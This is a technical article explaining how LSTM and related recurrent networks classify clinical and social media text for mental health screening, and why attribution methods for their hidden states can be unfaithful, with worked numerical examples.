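# Explaining recurrent neural networks that classify clinical text: hidden states, attribution methods and mental health screening

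## How a recurrent network classifies a clinical text, and what an explanation of it claims

A recurrent neural network is a machine learning model for sequential data, such as the words of a text or the samples of a sound recording. It processes one item at a time and after each item updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which is its only record of what it has processed. Researchers have trained such networks to classify clinical notes, counselling transcripts and social media posts by whether they show signs of depression, anxiety or suicidal thinking. The network outputs a probability for each condition. Nobody can tell by looking at the hidden state why a probability is high or low, so researchers use separate methods to explain it, usually by giving each word a score for its effect on the probability.

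Recurrent networks once dominated work on language, but most language models are now transformers, which compare the words of a text with one another directly instead of carrying a running summary from word to word. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes the change partly to training efficiency, because transformers make better use of each parameter and of long inputs than the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the best-known recurrent design. Depression research has also shifted toward transformers. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a systematic review, counts transformer features in 48 of 129 cases and older pre-trained word vectors in 31. *AttentionDep* (2025), a study of depression severity, uses recurrent networks only as baselines, and the early transformer BERT outperforms them. *Leakage-Aware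 Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses only transformers on 262,276 Reddit records.

Researchers still build new clinical classifiers on LSTMs. Bin Saeed and Ahmed (2025), in *Early Detection of Mental Health Issues Using Social Media Posts*, built one for Reddit, and *SleepDepNet* attaches an LSTM layer to a transformer. Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026), in *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Comorbid Depression, Anxiety, and Substance Use Disorder*, report that their LSTM classifier outperformed several transformers on Korean counselling sessions. Some large language models now use a recurrent state too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes hybrids that alternate ordinary attention layers with layers that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which saves memory on long texts.

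### One sentence, nine updates

Suppose a client says, "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March." A human listener hears a past episode that has ended. A recurrent classifier computes its answer, starting with a table that assigns each word a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so "hopeless" lies near "despairing". *Affective Conditioning on Hierarchical Attention Networks applied to Depression Detection* (Xezonaki, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses vectors of 300 numbers, already learned from a large collection of web text. Bin Saeed and Ahmed's network uses 128 numbers per word.

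Preprocessing may remove part of the client's sentence before this point. Bin Saeed and Ahmed remove stop words, which are short, frequent words that many text pipelines treat as noise. Common stop-word lists include "but" and "not". Deleting those two words turns "felt hopeless last year but not since March" into "felt hopeless last year since March", and no later layer can recover the difference.

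Assume all nine words survive. The network starts with a hidden state of zeros, $h_0$, and at each word combines the word's vector $x_t$ with the state left by the previous word:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes this step for a tool that plots hidden states over time. The network applies the same function with the same weights at every word. The state $h_3$, after "hopeless", depends on the first three words, and the state $h_9$, after "March", depends on all nine words and their order. Both vectors have the same length, so by $h_9$ the same few hundred numbers hold whatever the network retains of both "hopeless" and "not since March".

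A last layer turns $h_9$ into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. If the score for depression is 0.4 and the score for no depression is 1.2, the probability of depression is

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+e^{1.2}} \approx 0.31.$$

An engineer can also apply the same last layer after each earlier word. The probability might be 0.80 after "hopeless", barely change over "last year", and fall only after "not". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built *DeepSeer*, a debugging tool that displays intermediate predictions of this kind. They note that a programmer can halt ordinary software and read the value of a named variable, whereas halting a recurrent network yields a list of unnamed numbers.

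### The LSTM and its gates

The simplest recurrent network computes $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, so it replaces its whole state at every word. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* why this network trains badly on long inputs. Training adjusts the weights using an error signal passed back through the steps. The signal usually shrinks exponentially with distance, so the effect of recent words far outweighs the effect of early ones.

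The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control what enters and leaves it. In the form that most text classifiers use, the network first computes four weighted sums of the current word and the previous hidden state, each with its own weights:

$$a_k = b_k + U_k h_{t-1} + W_k x_t, \qquad k \in \{f, i, o, c\}$$

Three of the sums give the gates, $f_t = \sigma(a_f)$, $i_t = \sigma(a_i)$ and $o_t = \sigma(a_o)$. The fourth gives new candidate content for the cell, $\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(a_c)$. The cell state then becomes

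$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1},$$

and the hidden state is

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and training determines the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$. The forget gate $f_t$ controls what fraction of each old cell value to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ to add. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state, the only part the output layer receives.

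In an invented example, one entry of the cell state is 0.9 after the network reads "hopeless". When it then reads "not", the forget gate is 0.2, the input gate is 0.8 and the candidate is −0.5. The new value is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.22, and with an output gate of 0.9, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is about −0.19. All three gate values depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so "not" can have different effects after "hopeless" and after "happy". A trained network is harder to interpret than this example because no one has assigned an entry to hopelessness, and the word's effect may be spread over many entries.

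The cell update is a sum, so if the forget gate stays near 1, old content can pass forward through many steps almost unchanged, and the error signal can pass back the same way. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls the hidden state "fast" and the cell state "slow" for this reason. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states in their plots.

The original 1990s design had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, removed or altered one component at a time in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of their eight variants improved significantly on the standard version, and the forget gate and the output activation (the tanh in the last equation) mattered most. They did not test clinical text, so the ranking of components may not apply to it exactly.

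### Relatives of the LSTM

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) drops the LSTM's separate cell. Its hidden state is a blend of the old state and a candidate, $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, so a single update gate $z_t$ controls both how much of the old state to keep and how much of the candidate to add. A reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The GRU has no output gate, so it exposes its whole state at each step. Chung and colleagues could not establish which design is better. The LSTM did better on one of their two speech datasets and the GRU on the other.

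A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, is a pair of LSTMs, one running forwards and one backwards, with their hidden states joined at each word. For the client's sentence this changes what the state at "hopeless" can contain. The forward half has seen only "I felt hopeless", but the backward half has already passed through "March", "since", "not" and "but". Attribution gets harder to picture as a result, since the vector at the position of "hopeless" is no longer about that word and its past. Bin Saeed and Ahmed also do not classify from the last state. They take the largest value of each entry across all positions, so different entries of the final summary can come from different words. Among their text-only models the BiLSTM reached an F1 score of 0.722 and the one-way LSTM 0.716. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found.)

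Whole therapy sessions need something more. In the General Psychotherapy Corpus, a collection of transcribed sessions that Xezonaki and colleagues used, the average session has 196 turns of about 32 words each, or some 6,300 words. A flat network would have to carry an early remark through thousands of updates. A hierarchical model shortens the path by working in two stages. One recurrent network goes through the words of each turn and produces a vector for the turn, and a second goes through the turn vectors and produces a vector for the session. At both levels Xezonaki and colleagues use bidirectional GRUs and combine the hidden states by attention, a weighted average whose weights the model computes itself:

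$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma_j}}, \qquad t = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is a learned score for word $i$, and $t$ is the vector for the turn. The weights are positive and sum to 1. They apply to hidden states, each of which already mixes information from many words, so they may not rank the individual words by how much they mattered.

The hierarchical model averaged an F1 of 0.695 over the two classes on 1,262 sessions, compared with 0.484 for a classifier that used only word frequencies. With only the therapist's turns, the model still reached 0.647, close to the 0.681 it reached with only the client's. This complicates any explanation of its predictions, because some of the evidence for a client's depression evidently lies in how the therapist talks.

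### Order, position and the gap between posts

The nine words of the example can be rearranged into "Not last year, but since March, I felt hopeless," which reverses the meaning by placing the hopelessness in the present instead of the past. A model that only counts words must give both sentences the same probability. A recurrent network can tell them apart because each update depends on the state before it. Word order within a sentence is the temporal cue that recurrent networks suit best. Whether a particular trained network uses it has to be tested, because a network can classify many texts well by reacting to "hopeless" and little else.

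Position within a session is a different cue. The client may say the sentence in the second minute, in answer to a routine question about history, or in the fortieth, after talking mostly about something else. A hierarchical model can detect this difference because its second-level network processes turns in order. However, the network doesn't track elapsed time, so it treats two consecutive turns as equally close whether they are separated by a long silence or spoken in quick exchange.

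The timing of social media posts also matters, since five despairing posts in one night may contain the same words as five spread over a year. A standard LSTM advances one step per item regardless of the interval, so it needs the interval as an input. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, a study of Reddit-style risk detection, notes that transformers in this field mostly work on single posts and miss the links between them.

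 Its remark covers work on several social media platforms, not Reddit alone.

Bin Saeed and Ahmed use each post's timestamp to derive the month, day, hour and weekday, plus markers for weekends and working hours. Adding these features raised F1 from 0.722 to 0.738. The gain is small, and the larger model had nearly twice the parameters, so timing may not account for all of it. The features also describe only when a single post went up. The dataset doesn't identify who wrote each post, so nobody can compute the time between two posts by the same person. The hour is also a doubtful sign of sleeplessness, because the timestamps are in Universal Time. The busy period that the study reports, from 4 PM to 6 AM, would begin around noon in New York.

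### What the probability is for

Screening identifies people who need a closer assessment. Diagnosis comes afterwards, when a clinician has more information. A screening tool can err by flagging someone who is well or by missing someone who is ill. A wrong flag can lead to an unnecessary appointment, some worry and perhaps an unwelcome entry in a record, but the assessment that follows can correct the mistake. Someone who is missed may not be checked again, and if they are having suicidal thoughts, they may die.

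The difference in cost determines where to set the threshold. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed case and $C_F$ the cost of a wrong flag. For a person with probability $p$, staying silent has an expected cost of $pC_M$ and flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, so flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the client who scored 0.31 doesn't get a call. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the same client gets a call. Lowering the threshold also tends to flag more people who are not depressed. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, a tool that flags 90% of the depressed people and 10% of the others produces 90 correct flags and 90 wrong ones.

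The discussion so far assumes that 0.31 is a probability of depression, but such a score often measures something else. Boulila and colleagues point out that Reddit datasets usually label a post by the forum in which it appeared, and that people post in a depression forum without meeting the criteria for the disorder. A classifier trained this way estimates how likely a text is to come from that forum. Its classes, like those of Bin Saeed and Ahmed, are all mental health categories, so its errors show which conditions it confuses but give little evidence of how well it distinguishes ill people from well ones. Counselling data are closer to clinical data, but they may also lack formal diagnoses. Choi and colleagues, for instance, relied on psychologists' judgement of the transcripts instead.

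### What an explanation claims

An attribution assigns each input word a score meant to measure how much the word contributed to one prediction. Methods compute the scores from gradients, from the effect of deleting words, or from weights inside the model. For the client's sentence, the scores might be +0.35 for "hopeless", −0.30 for "not", −0.12 for "March" and almost nothing for the rest, displayed as a heat-map in two colours. These scores describe the network, although a reader could easily take them as describing the client. They can be wrong about the network even when its prediction is right.

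*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output.

In the pipeline that deletes "not" before the network runs, the classifier might still return 0.31 because "last year" was common in training texts labelled as not depressed. A separate text generator might then give the reason that the client reports the hopelessness ended in March. A clinician would find this convincing, but it is unfaithful because the network never received the word "not", on which the reason depends. The next client, who says "I have felt hopeless since last year", may get the same low score.

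Now suppose that a faithful attribution for the same classifier puts nearly all the weight on "last year" and none on "hopeless". The clinician finds this absurd and blames the explanation, although the fault is in the classifier. Rejecting the attribution for a more convincing one would hide that fault. An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems that put a model's internal vectors into words and then rebuild the vectors from the words. Such a system could in principle develop a code that allows perfect reconstruction but that people can't understand.

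Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that the gap is common. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked them to name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and for 19.2% of those that were symptoms. The test is harsh, because removing a finding may have lowered the model's confidence without changing the answer, or the rest of the case may have implied the finding anyway. Even so, the models' stated reasons were a poor guide to what their answers depended on.

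Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model made its predictions. Evidence of faithfulness can come from testing the model itself, for example by erasing the words with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes.

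Heat-maps also rely on the assumption that each word contributes independently of the others. The client's sentence violates this assumption because the effect of "not" depends on "hopeless", five words away.

counting both ends, and one score per word has nowhere to record that dependence. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly expect no method to be faithful everywhere. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the use in hand. For screening, the inputs that most need checking are sentences like the client's, where a negation or a date decides on which side of the threshold a person falls.

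## Theory: why the hidden state does not show its reasons

An engineer can print every number in the hidden state after the client's last word, along with every weight that produced it. The printout still gives no reason for the probability of 0.31. Five features of the computation account for this: compression, distribution, dependence on history, multiplication by gates, and saturation. They occur together in any LSTM, but they cause different kinds of trouble for an explanation. (A unit, below, is one entry of the hidden state or the cell state.)

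### Compression

A network with 256 units has a hidden state of 256 numbers, whether the text is nine words long or 6,300, the length of the average therapy session. At 32 bits each, those numbers hold at most 8,192 bits. A word drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits to record, so the state can hold at most 616 such words. Real speech is more predictable and needs fewer bits per word, but the 8,192-bit limit stays the same however long the session is. Zhou (2026) proves a more general result in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*. If neither the size of the state nor the work per step grows with the text, the number of separate facts a model can recall has a fixed ceiling.

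Trained networks store much less than the theoretical limit. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* that all the common designs could store about one real number from a single input vector per hidden unit. By that measure, a 256-unit state could not hold even one 300-number word vector exactly, although identifying the word would take far less information.

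Collins and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this kind of memory rarely limits performance in practice. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier needs to keep only the information relevant to the label. For the client's sentence, a single number meaning roughly "hopelessness, now over" might be enough, and the network can then discard the words that led to it. "I was in despair until the spring" might leave almost the same state, and nobody could tell from the state alone which sentence the client had spoken. Compression may therefore remove the evidence for a prediction without making the prediction worse. An explanation has to go back to the text and trace the computation forwards or backwards, which the other four features complicate.

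### Distribution

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured how much each unit changes when a given word arrives, averaged over all the word's occurrences. It found that a word generally changes almost every unit, and that a unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. Because units do not each stand for one idea, a clinician cannot read even the network's conclusion off the state unit by unit. In an LSTM with 600 cell units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of change across the units, while "for" produced a different one. The network had evidently separated pronouns from prepositions through the pattern across units rather than through any single unit.

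A hidden state with two units illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the network adds (0.6, 0.8) to the state to represent hopelessness and (0.8, −0.6) to represent the past. A text about past hopelessness then gives (1.4, 0.2). The first unit is positive for either idea alone and for both together, so a positive value does not show which is present. Someone who knows the two directions can recover both ideas by taking the dot product of the state with each: 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 for hopelessness, and 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for the past. This calculation requires the directions, which nobody knows in advance in a real network.

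Much interpretability research assumes that such directions exist. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept. Recurrent networks can violate it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained GRUs to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, encoded each token's position by the scale at which they stored the token, so no direction belonged to one position. Networks with 128 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The hypothesis may therefore hold for a clinical classifier of ordinary size, but this needs to be tested.

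Text also rules out a technique that works on images. To find out what a unit in an image network responds to, researchers adjust the pixels little by little to maximize the unit's value, then look at the resulting image. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the inputs of a text network are discrete. "Sad" cannot be changed gradually into "hopeless" with a real word at every step.

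### Dependence on history

The change a word makes to the state depends on the previous state. In the earlier invented example, the forget gate was 0.2 at the word "not", and the cell value fell from 0.9 to −0.22. The change is −1.12, of which −0.72 comes from erasing old content and −0.40 from adding new content.

If a different opening leaves the same unit at −0.9, and the gates and the candidate stay the same, the new value is 0.2 × (−0.9) − 0.40 = −0.58, a change of +0.32. The same word now raises the unit's value instead of lowering it. In a real network, the gates and the candidate would also differ.

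Ming and colleagues therefore report an average response for each word and plot the spread around it. These averages describe how the network usually responds to a word. A list of the words that most raise a depression score, compiled over thousands of posts, can be correct on average and still be wrong about whether "not" raises or lowers the score in a particular sentence.

### Multiplication by gates

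In a model that adds up a score for each word, every word's contribution is its score. An LSTM multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and there is no natural way to divide a product among its factors. The new content in the example is the input gate times the candidate, 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40. Setting either factor to zero removes all of it. If each factor gets credit for what its removal would change, the credits total −0.80, twice the product itself. *MambaLRP* (2024), which explains a newer family of gated recurrent models, derives the same doubling for the common method of multiplying each input by its gradient, and corrects it by treating half of the product as a constant.

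Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare four rules for dividing such a product. The rules belong to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the prediction and passes it backwards, sharing it out at each step. Two of the rules use the values that enter the sigmoid and the tanh, here 1.39 for the gate and −0.55 for the candidate. Applied to the −0.40 of the example, the four rules give:

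| Rule | Credit to the input gate | Credit to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All to the candidate | 0 | −0.40 |
| Equal halves | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| In proportion to the two values | −0.66 | +0.26 |
| In proportion to their absolute sizes | −0.29 | −0.11 |

Every row sums to −0.40, but the sign of the candidate's share depends on the rule. The rule also affects the share assigned to each word, because the gate and the candidate depend on the current word and the earlier text in different proportions.

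Arras and colleagues favour assigning all the relevance to the candidate. They argue that gates regulate the flow of information rather than carry it. They also give a mathematical reason. The method measures contributions from the nearest point at which the product of gate and candidate is zero, and because a sigmoid gate never reaches zero, the candidate must be zero at that point. This argument is exact only if the tanh is replaced by a function that does not level off.

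Negation is an awkward case for this rule. Suppose that "hopeless" supplied all of the 0.9. The final −0.22 consists of 0.18 left over from "hopeless" and −0.40 added by "not", and the rule credits the two words with those amounts because they are what remains in the cell. The forget gate gets no credit for erasing the other 0.72. Another option is to credit each word with the change that occurred when it arrived, which gives +0.90 to "hopeless" and −1.12 to "not". Both divisions sum to −0.22, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers are still proposing new rules. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati, 2026) introduces symmetric rules for an image model, including one for products of three factors.

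### Saturation

The sigmoid and the tanh are nearly flat at their extremes. Suppose a cell value is 3, entirely because of the word "hopeless". The tanh turns it into 0.995. Raising the cell value to 3.1 changes the output by less than 0.001, so the gradient is close to zero. A gradient-based method therefore assigns the word almost no importance, even though deleting it would take the output from 0.995 to 0.

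Deletion can fail as well. If the client says "hopeless" three times and each mention adds 1.5, the cell value is 4.5 and the output is 0.9998. Deleting any one mention still leaves an output of 0.995. A method that deletes one word at a time would therefore assign almost no importance to each mention, although together the three account for the entire output. Shahroudnejad describes methods that deal with flat gradients by comparing the input with a neutral reference instead of making a small change to it.

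Gates also saturate, and an LSTM needs forget gates near 1 to carry information over hundreds of words. The slope of a sigmoid whose output is $f$ equals $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a gate value of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022) show in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* that training has difficulty reaching values near 1 because the slope there is small. They designed a gate that learns these values faster, but they also prove that the slope of any smooth gate of this general kind must approach zero as the gate saturates. The small slope also affects explanations, because a word that holds a forget gate at 0.999 preserves everything in that part of the memory, yet the gradient through the gate barely reflects the word's effect.

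### How the influence of an early word fades

The cell update shows how quickly a direct influence declines. For one unit, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$. If the gates and candidates stay fixed, a small change in $c_{t-1}$ changes $c_t$ by $f_t$ times as much. Repeating the step from word $t$ to the last word $T$ gives

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} = f_{t+1} \times f_{t+2} \times \cdots \times f_T = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s .$$

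If the gate has a constant value $f$, the product is $f^{\,T-t}$, which declines exponentially as the distance $T-t$ grows. Its time constant, $-1/\ln f$, is the number of words over which the influence falls to about 37% of its initial value.

| Forget gate | Time constant in words | Left after 100 words | Left after 6,300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.6% | practically nothing |
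| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% | practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% | 0.2% |

Forget gates of 0.95 and 0.999 look almost alike on a plot, but after 100 words a unit with the higher value retains about 150 times as much of what it stored. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can retain information for several hundred steps, though many units retain it for far less time. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) estimated the time constants in an LSTM trained to predict the next word of English text, and more than 90% were below 10 words. A few units had time constants of up to about 150 words, so the state as a whole forgets more slowly than its typical unit. Next-word prediction favors the use of recent words, so a network that classifies whole sessions may learn longer time constants.

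Treating the gate as constant is also a simplification. If 99 gates are at 0.999 and one is at 0.05, only 4.5% of the influence survives, although the average gate value is still 0.99. A single "but" or "not" that closes the gate can therefore remove most of the influence of earlier words in one step.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, approach the problem through the hidden state. They write the saliency of an early word as a chain of factors $\partial h_i / \partial h_{i-1}$, one for each later word. Every factor contains several terms with recurrent weight matrices, which they drop on the ground that these terms vanish over time if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. What remains is

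$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} \approx o_i \odot \left(1-\tanh^2(c_i)\right) \odot f_i .$$

This includes the output gate and the slope of the tanh, which the cell-state product omits. Both do affect the prediction. *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) notes that a gradient coming from the output has to pass through them to enter the cell, so a closed output gate blocks it. On the direct path, however, the gradient passes through them once. It then travels from cell state to cell state, where only the forget gates act on it:

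$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} = o_T\left(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\right)\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s .$$

The formula of Ismail and colleagues applies the two extra factors again at every word, as if the cell's content had to leave through the output gate and come back each time. With an output gate of 0.9, a tanh slope of 0.9 and a forget gate of 0.999, the direct path retains 73% of the gradient after 100 words, whereas the repeated formula leaves less than a billionth. Ismail and colleagues are right that forget gates below 1 make the influence of early words fade, but their approximation greatly overstates how fast this happens.

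Both derivations leave out the indirect routes. The word "hopeless" changes the hidden state, which changes the gates and the candidate at the next word, and so on to the end. Mahto and colleagues say that their time constants ignore this leakage. The eigenvalue condition does not safely justify ignoring it, because a trained network may not satisfy the condition, and indirect routes can strengthen or cancel the direct influence. The product of forget gates therefore describes only one important path. The full gradient, which software computes automatically, also includes all the indirect routes.

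Replacing the gradient with relevance propagation does not remove the fading. Arras and colleagues derive the relevance of an early word under a similar simplification and obtain the same product of forget gates, multiplied by what the word put into the cell. The classifier's design matters more. In a BiLSTM that joins the final states of its two halves, the first word is the last one the backward half processes, so the words in the middle are the farthest from an end. A network that pools or averages the hidden states at all positions gives each word a shorter route to the output.

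### Why a small gradient does not prove that a word went unused

On the direct path, a small gradient goes with a small remaining contribution, because the forget gates shrink both the gradient and the stored content to 0.6%. Through the indirect routes, a word with a small gradient can still have a lasting effect, because it can push the network into a stable state that later steps maintain.

A simple recurrent network with one unit is enough to show this. Let $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting from zero. If every input after the first is zero, the unit settles at about 0.995 when the first input is positive and −0.995 when it is negative. The first input alone determines the output, even after a thousand steps. Yet once the unit has settled, each step multiplies the gradient with respect to the first input by 3 × (1 − 0.995²), or about 0.03, so after ten steps it is close to zero.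 The gradient is small because a slight change to the first input would not alter the outcome, even though changing its sign would reverse it.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that trained networks often settle into stable regions, or attractors. In one sentiment classifier, these attractors form a line. Gradients can also fail to show which inputs a network uses. On synthetic data, an LSTM that Ismail and colleagues trained was 98.6% accurate, but its saliency map missed the informative part of the sequence. If an early sentence in a counselling transcript has low saliency, the network may not have used it, or the sentence may have determined the classification at the start. To tell which, someone has to change the sentence and run the classifier again.

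### Which of the causes also affect transformers

Transformers also spread concepts over many units of their internal vectors, and most work on the linear representation hypothesis is about transformers. These vectors depend on context, since a transformer computes its vector for "not" from the surrounding words. Attention multiplies a weight by a vector, and both depend on the input. The softmax that produces the weights also saturates. At a weight of 0.99, its slope with respect to that word's own score is 0.0099, the same as for a sigmoid gate at 0.99.

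Compression into a fixed-size state is specific to recurrent networks. A transformer that processes text from left to right keeps vectors for every earlier word, so its memory grows with the text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes attention as a direct mechanism for selecting positions in that text. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings, which no model with a fixed-size state can do. A transformer classifier may also compress the text into one vector just before its output layer, but the vectors for individual words can still be inspected.

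The fading of the gradient from word to word is also a problem specific to recurrent networks. In a transformer with 12 layers, the gradient crosses 12 layers to reach any word, whether the text has nine words or 500. In an LSTM that classifies from its last state, the number of steps grows with the word's distance from the end of the text. Attention on top of a recurrent network, as in the hierarchical model of counselling sessions, connects the output directly to every turn, but only through the turn's hidden state.

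## What inspection of trained networks has found

The equations of an LSTM allow its hidden state to be opaque, but training might still produce a network that uses the state's 256 numbers in a simple way. Researchers have looked for such simplicity in trained networks, first by plotting units one at a time and later by analysing how the whole state changes as the network processes text. Most of the networks they examined classify customer and film reviews or predict the next character of a text.

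### Readable units

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They then coloured each character by the value of a single cell. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and declined with every character until the line break, so it tracked position in the line. Another was active only inside quotation marks, and stayed active for about 230 characters, although training had passed the error signal back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

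They also counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept their contents for very long stretches. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) repeated the count on a much smaller GRU and describes such results as hard to interpret. A forget gate's value doesn't show what information the cell is keeping.

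Readable cells are also a minority. People could interpret only around 10% of the cells in Karpathy's networks by eye, according to Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*. The other 90% also contribute to the prediction. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, cite evidence that units with interpretable behaviour matter no more to a network's performance than other units. Quotations are also an easy case, because punctuation shows exactly where they start and stop, while nothing in a counselling transcript marks the start of hopelessness so clearly.

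Disabling a unit can show whether it matters, which a plot cannot do. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) did this with networks of only 12 units in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*. In one task, a network received images of a moving block and later had to report its size, direction and brightness. They estimated how much information about each answer passed through each unit, then set groups of units to zero. As they had predicted, disabling the units that carried information about size did the most damage to the answers about size. However, several units usually shared the information about an answer, and one unit often carried information about more than one answer. Under some training conditions, the information also moved between units in the time between the images and the answer. If a clinical classifier behaved this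 way, a unit labelled "hopelessness" could carry that information at one word but no longer carry it a few words later.

### Tools for looking at many units

LSTMVis, a plotting tool by Strobelt and colleagues, lets a user test a guess about what a group of units responds to. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the dataset for other passages that activate the same units. If a user selects "felt hopeless", for example, matches that all express despair would support the guess that the units respond to despair, while matches that are all phrases following the word "I" would weaken it. Strobelt and colleagues designed the tool for people who build and train networks, and left people who only use the predictions, a group that includes clinicians, to future work.

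The tool by Ming and colleagues, RNNVis, groups units with the words that change them most and draws each group of words as a word cloud. It also uses a simple identity. The hidden state starts at zero, so the final state is the sum of all the changes along the way. If $u$ is the output layer's weight vector for a class and $\Delta h_t$ is the change at word $t$, then

$$e^{u^\top h_T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{u^\top \Delta h_t}.$$

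The left side is the numerator of the softmax, with one factor for each word. For the client who said "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March", the score for depression was 0.4. Suppose "hopeless" added 1.5 to this score, "not" subtracted 1.1 and the other words added nothing. The factors for "hopeless" and "not" are then 4.48 and 0.33, and their product is 1.49, or $e^{0.4}$. This factorization is exact, but the factor for "not" applies only after the words "I felt hopeless last year, but".

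Tools for inspecting recurrent networks go out of date quickly. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their debugging tool with LSTMVis and RNNVis but could not run either on their networks because both depended on outdated frameworks.

### Simpler stand-ins

Another approach replaces the network with a model that people can read. A hidden Markov model has a short list of states, a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one, and a typical output for each. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted one with 20 states to the state vectors of an LSTM that predicted characters. The 20 states were easy to inspect but left out much of what made the LSTM accurate. On two of the three text collections, the fitted model predicted the next character worse than every other model they compared, including a 10-state hidden Markov model trained directly on the text.

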